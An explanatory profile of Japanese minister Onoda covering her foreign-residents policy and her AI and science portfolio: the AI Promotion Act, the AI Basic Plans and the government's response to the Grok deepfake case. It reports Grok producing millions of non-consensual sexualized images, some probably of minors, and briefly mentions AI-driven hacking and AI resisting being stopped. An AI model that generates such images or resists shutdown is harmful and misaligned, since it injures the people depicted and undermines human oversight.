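At her first press conference as a minister, Onoda said that crime and disruptive behaviour by some foreign nationals, and misuse of public systems, were making Japanese people feel anxious and unfairly treated. FCCJ (2026), a profile by David McNeill and Karyn Nishimura for the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, quotes these remarks and is among the most detailed criticisms of her work. Onoda had declined the club's repeated invitations to speak there.

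The government adopted a package of measures on foreign residents in January 2026. In August it raised the fee for renewing or changing a residence status from 6,000 yen to 75,000 yen, and the fee for permanent residence twentyfold to 200,000 yen. Applicants for permanent residence will also have to show that their household income is consistently above the average for comparable Japanese households. The justice minister is responsible for much of this, so Onoda is better described as the policy's coordinator and public face than as its sole author.

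#### A permit or a right?

Onoda made her best-known statement on the subject when a reporter asked about the rights of permanent residents. She told the reporter to be careful with words: "It is a permit, granted after meeting the requirements, not a right." She had made the same argument in her June 2024 newsletter, more than a year before she became the minister for foreign residents. She probably objected because the everyday Japanese term for permanent residence, *eijūken*, literally means a right to reside permanently.

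Onoda is correct about how people obtain permanent residence. Immigration law lets the justice minister grant it to those who meet the conditions, and in 1978 Japan's Supreme Court held that the constitution does not guarantee foreigners a right to remain in the country. But in the same judgment the court recognised that foreigners in Japan have most constitutional rights, within the limits of the residence system. The state also needs a legal ground to revoke permanent residence. So people can have rights as permanent residents even though the status begins as a permit, and Onoda's answer left that out.

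#### Her critics and her replies

McNeill and Nishimura argue that Onoda's title treats foreigners as a problem to manage instead of as part of Japanese society. They also see a contradiction in the policy. Foreigners make up about 3 per cent of the population, and about 68,000 people are in Japan illegally. Meanwhile, the government has more than doubled the ceiling for one class of skilled-worker visa, to 820,000 over five years, because employers need staff. Jeff Kingston of Temple University's Japan campus calls this a "kleenex approach" to foreign labour, meaning that workers are used and then thrown away.

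The ceiling does not by itself contradict Onoda's position, since a government can admit more workers and still enforce its rules strictly. Kingston's criticism applies more directly to the new conditions for permanent residence, because a worker Japan recruited to fill a shortage may never earn enough to settle there.

Some critics have also brought up Onoda's background. In a 2021 speech to Columbia Business School, she said that children at nursery school had hit her and told her to go back to America. She has called it "ridiculous" to expect her to be "foreigner friendly" because of her parentage, and says that belonging to a minority does not oblige anyone to think a certain way. That is a fair reply to people who judge her by her ancestry, but it does not address objections to the policy itself.

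The sharpest factual dispute followed Onoda's visit to Fuchu Prison in Tokyo in July 2026. She told journalists that one in four inmates there were foreign nationals and that the visit had strengthened her belief in a stricter response to crimes by foreigners. The figure was correct for Fuchu (about 24 per cent of 1,727 inmates), but the authorities send prisoners who struggle with Japanese there, where interpreters are available. Across all Japanese prisons, the share was 6.9 per cent. That is still about twice the foreign share of the population, though foreign residents are younger on average than Japanese people, and prisons also hold foreigners who do not live in Japan.

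People shared her remark online as evidence of a wave of crime by foreigners. A few days later Onoda criticised that reading and said it was "extremely regrettable" that people had reacted after "seeing only the headline". The correction was useful, but she had herself left out the reason for Fuchu's high figure when she first cited it.

Her next major task is a basic policy on how Japan should accept foreigners. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara asked her at a ministers' meeting on 24 July to have it ready by the end of the financial year in March 2027. The policy is to draw on population projections and an expert panel's advice. It must also take account of a programme the justice minister is designing to teach foreigners Japanese and the country's rules.

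## What did she do and say as minister for AI strategy and science?

Onoda was responsible for AI and science for almost eleven months, until the September 2026 reshuffle. She inherited the AI Promotion Act from Kiuchi. His bill followed an advisory council's interim report of February 2025, according to the minutes of a later council meeting, 内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). Onoda's job was to turn the new law into a plan and to use its powers when something went wrong.

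### What the AI Promotion Act allows

The Act is mainly a law for promoting AI. An early Cabinet Office outline of the bill lists its principles: Japan should keep the ability to develop AI itself, make its AI industry more competitive, ensure that developers and users act transparently and properly, and take a leading part in international cooperation. The Act gave Onoda four main tools:

- **Coordination.** The AI Strategy Headquarters brings the cabinet together under the prime minister. The AI minister is one of its deputy heads, and it can ask ministries for documents and help.
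- **Planning.** The government must have an AI Basic Plan, which assigns work to each ministry.
- **Guidelines.** The government publishes non-binding guidance on the proper development and use of AI.
- **Investigation and advice.** Under Article 16, the government can study cases in which misuse of AI has harmed people's rights, and then give companies guidance and advice.

The Act did not let Onoda license AI models, block their release or order a company to withdraw one. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, but the Act has no fines and no other penalty for refusing. Other laws still apply, so police can arrest someone who uses AI for fraud, and an artist can sue over a copied work.

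The law firm Hogan Lovells contrasts this with the European Union, which has a single set of rules that companies must comply with in advance. The firm advises companies in Japan to watch non-binding guidance, the government's own use of AI and the work of the AI Safety Institute, a public body that evaluates AI systems.

### How the government makes the plan

The AI Basic Plan goes through four stages:

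1. Cabinet Office officials write a draft with advice from an expert panel. Its chair is Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. Onoda attended the panel on 4 November 2025 and 26 June 2026. Other members came from universities, law firms and companies such as Sony, NEC and the AI developer Sakana AI.
2. The government invites public comments, although the law does not require it to.
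3. The AI Strategy Headquarters agrees the draft.
4. The cabinet adopts it as government policy.

Onoda presented both drafts to the Headquarters during her term. According to the minutes, the December 2025 and July 2026 meetings each lasted ten minutes and approved the draft unchanged. Most of the text in the minutes is ministers describing what their own departments would do. The negotiation therefore took place earlier, among officials, ministries and the panel. The minutes record that Onoda explained the drafts but not what she said, so the plans are good evidence of what the government agreed but weak evidence of her personal views.

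### The first plan

The Headquarters agreed on Japan's first AI Basic Plan on 19 December 2025, and the cabinet adopted it on 23 December. Its subtitle referred to "Japan's revival" through "trustworthy AI", and it aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The Cabinet Office's text divides the work into four parts: using AI, developing it, governing it, and adapting jobs and institutions to it.

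The figures came from Takaichi, who gave ministers seven instructions at the December meeting. She said the government would invest more than 1 trillion yen in AI measures "for the time being". An economic package had already set aside more than 400 billion yen. She also wanted more than 100,000 government employees to have access to Gennai, the government's generative AI service, from May 2026. By July the government counted 180,000 with access, but the digital minister was responsible for Gennai, not Onoda.

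Two of the instructions were for Onoda. She was to work with the economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, to expand the AI Safety Institute to about 200 people, which Takaichi described as the size of its British counterpart. She was also to produce a fuller plan by the summer of 2026, with investment targets and a roadmap for public and private spending.

### The second plan

Onoda presented the draft of the second plan on 10 July 2026. The draft attributes the quick revision to the spread of AI agents, systems that plan a task, carry it out and correct their own mistakes. It also acknowledges that until 2025 Japan was falling further behind growing economies in AI use and private investment.

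The draft's central idea, "AI transformation" or AX, is that organisations should redesign their decisions and working methods around AI instead of adding it to old routines. It concentrates on "vertical AI", which is built for one field, such as medicine or shipbuilding, and "physical AI", which controls machines, such as robots and self-driving vehicles. The government expects vertical AI to turn the experience of skilled workers into data, which physical AI would then use to act in factories, on building sites and elsewhere.

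The draft gives expected public and private investment up to 2040:

| Field | Expected investment to 2040 |
|---|---|
| Vertical AI | 23.1 trillion yen |
| Physical AI, especially robots | 10.5 trillion yen |
| Semiconductors for systems that combine AI and machines | 68.0 trillion yen |

These sums include money that companies have yet to commit, so they are not budgets. The largest is for chips. The draft also cites a forecast that faster adoption of AI would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain.

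The economic case is based largely on the shortage of workers. In slides from July 2026, the Cabinet Office put the fall in the working-age population outside Tokyo at about 15 million over 30 years. It cited an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2 per cent of working hours, equal to about 12 million workers. That would cover much of the loss, but only if the savings came in the jobs and regions that lack people, and a national average cannot show whether they would.

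The draft also calls for "AI sovereignty". Japan would avoid depending too much on one country or company, partly by using several AI models, and would keep control of the systems behind government, defence and key infrastructure. These aims overlapped with Onoda's other work on economic security.

#### Strategies for particular sectors

At the same meeting, Onoda presented interim strategies for vertical AI. Takaichi grouped the fields by whether they would make industry more competitive, ease labour shortages, or strengthen strategic areas such as defence and cybersecurity. The health minister named drug discovery, medical care and nursing care as priorities. The police strategy covers emergency calls, cyberattacks, lone attackers and loosely organised crime groups whose members often do not know one another.

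According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, Takaichi told Onoda to work out the details and deal with problems common to all the sectors, such as training staff and linking data. Akazawa was responsible for robots, and his ministry wanted about 10 million of them in use by 2040. Takaichi also told Onoda to arrange for Japan to host an international AI summit soon, an instruction she had first given ministers in December.

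Onoda had ten weeks left in the post. In October the government asked Furukawa to review the AI Promotion Act and strengthen the AI Safety Institute, so both tasks were unfinished when Onoda left.

#### A complaint about the consultation

The clearest criticism of how Onoda's office made the plan came from the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group that shared its aims. In *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026), the association objected that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the outline. It asked for about a month and noted that it had made a similar complaint about the AI guidelines adopted in December.

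The association had a good case. Onoda announced the outline on 22 June, and the Headquarters approved the draft 18 days later. The final version kept the outline's chapter headings, although the wording within them could still change. Takaichi's summer deadline explains the hurry in June, but not why the government had also rushed the guidelines. Onoda has made no known reply.

J-CAST News (2026), in *小野田大臣会見でまた珍事*, reported that a journalist at Onoda's press conference on the outline ignored the limit of one question per outlet, and that people online were discussing how Onoda parroted her replies.

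### What she said about AI and its risks

Onoda spoke about AI mainly at press conferences and in parliament. 日本時事新聞 counted 83 answers she gave as a minister in the upper house's special committee on digital society and AI, where she normally spoke for the government.

#### Promotion

In her November 2025 newsletter, Onoda described AI as a technology that shapes national power and is essential for solving social problems and strengthening industry. She wrote that Japan should first try using AI, then use it to create new products and ideas, launching a "counter-offensive" in the global race. She promised the necessary support and rules but named no specific risk in the passage on AI.

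Takaichi used the same word, "counter-offensive", when the Headquarters agreed on the first plan in December. The newsletter shows that Onoda supported the government's push for AI, but Takaichi's use of the word makes it weak evidence that the idea was Onoda's.

#### Misuse: the Grok case

Onoda's best-documented action on AI concerned Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into the social network X. Around the end of 2025, users began asking it to undress real people in photographs or put them in sexual poses. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, reports about 3 million such images worldwide between 29 December and 9 January, of which about 23,000 probably showed minors.

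On 14 January xAI announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The block applied to all X users, including paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

Two days later, at a press conference after a cabinet meeting on 16 January, Onoda said the Cabinet Office had asked X to make immediate improvements and had received no response. If the situation did not improve, she said, "We plan to promptly examine all possible options, including legal measures", as quoted in Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). The government also asked X to report how it would deal with the problem, and said it might issue guidance under the AI Promotion Act, according to a Kyodo report carried by Bernama (2026).

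*Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action* (Kwaak, 2026) called this Japan's sternest warning yet to the company. But guidance was the strongest step available under the AI Promotion Act, and X could have ignored it without paying a fine. Real legal pressure would have required other laws, such as those on obscenity and defamation, or a new one.

xAI announced the block before Onoda's warning and after criticism from many countries, so Japan cannot take credit for it. It is unclear whether X ever sent the plan the government had asked for. In this case Onoda was willing to name a company and threaten action, although the government generally relied on cooperation.

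Six months later, the draft of the second plan promised to use Article 16 investigations more quickly and to keep the Act under review. It also called for more public advice services for people harmed by AI. The draft mentioned deepfakes among the incidents that had caused public concern but did not name Grok.

#### Copyright and voices

Onoda had reason to take up AI and copyright, since she was also minister for intellectual property and her first questions in parliament had been about protecting fan artists. Since 2019, Japan's Copyright Act has generally let AI developers copy works for training without permission, provided that the purpose is data analysis and the copying does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Publishing an AI-made picture that closely copies an existing character can still be infringement.

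Anime and game studios have trouble finding out whether an AI developer used their work. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office finished consulting the public on a proposed "principle code" for generative AI. AI companies would disclose information such as details of their training data, or explain why they had not. The code was voluntary, in keeping with the rest of Japan's approach.

The draft of the second plan also promised more transparency, help with infringement cases and efforts to get payments to the owners of creative works. It does not specify how much AI companies should pay, or whether they should need permission for training. Onoda is not known to have commented on either question. Her newsletter promised to carry out the government's intellectual property plan and make Japan's creative industries more competitive, but did not connect either goal to AI.

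Her record on fan works does not settle the matter, because a politician could support fan artists and still side with the many professional artists who want more control over how AI companies use their work.

Copyright protects a recorded performance but not the sound of a person's voice, so someone who trains AI to imitate a voice actor may escape a copyright claim. Japanese courts recognise a right of publicity, which lets famous people object when others exploit their name or image for profit, but how it applies to AI voices is uncertain.

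The second plan's draft proposed issuing guidelines on this and considering changes to the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. An economy ministry panel was studying the idea just before Onoda left the post. According to Branc's *生成AIによる「声・肖像」の無断利用、現行法の限界について議論* (2026), groups representing actors and voice actors gave the panel evidence on the limits of current law and estimates of their losses. The panel also discussed how to decide whether two voices are similar enough. Parliament had not changed the law when she left.

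#### National security and hacking

By the summer of 2026 the government was worried about advanced AI models that could find unknown flaws in software and use them to attack computer systems. Its response was Project YATA-Shield, a cybersecurity programme. The programme includes:

- warnings to companies that run key infrastructure, with the first measures in finance before other industries follow
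- checks of important government systems, using advanced AI to find weaknesses
- cooperation with foreign governments, AI developers and software companies
- tests of AI models' hacking abilities by the AI Safety Institute.

The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, was also responsible for cybersecurity, and the Cabinet Secretariat led the programme. Onoda had a narrower role, in that she had been told to help expand the AI Safety Institute and presented a draft plan that included the programme. Takaichi said at the July meeting that the government would review the 2025 AI Promotion Act so that it could evaluate high-performance AI. This suggests the government no longer thought the Act was enough for such models.

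Onoda's own statements on security were more general. In her newsletter she wrote that science and technology mattered more as the world became less secure, and that Japan had to stop important technologies from leaking abroad. She is not known to have explained how she would respond to an AI model that is unusually good at hacking.

#### Loss of human control

Onoda has also made no known statement on whether people could lose control of advanced AI. The second plan's draft comes closest to the subject when it discusses responsibility for AI agents. It describes three arrangements under debate, without choosing one: a person takes part in the task itself, a person designs and supervises a process that AI carries out, or people stay in the lead and use AI as a tool.

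The draft also calls for technical controls on AI models and for research into who should be liable when an agent causes harm. The dangers it lists include chains of failures, unclear responsibility, job losses and cyberattacks that AI carries out by itself. These overlap with worries about control, but the draft mostly treats them as problems of management, law and security. It does not discuss in detail how the government would respond if an AI system resisted attempts to stop it.

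### The science plan

Onoda took over science policy as the government was preparing its seventh Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan, which covers five years from April 2026. In her newsletter she called this an especially important time to become minister. She wanted to strengthen Japanese research substantially and support innovation in AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

AI and science policy overlapped in "AI for Science", a programme to use AI throughout research, from finding new ideas to running experiments. Under the draft AI plan, researchers would get long-term support, more computing power and better access to data. The education and science ministry leads most of this work, while Onoda's job was to coordinate science policy across the government.
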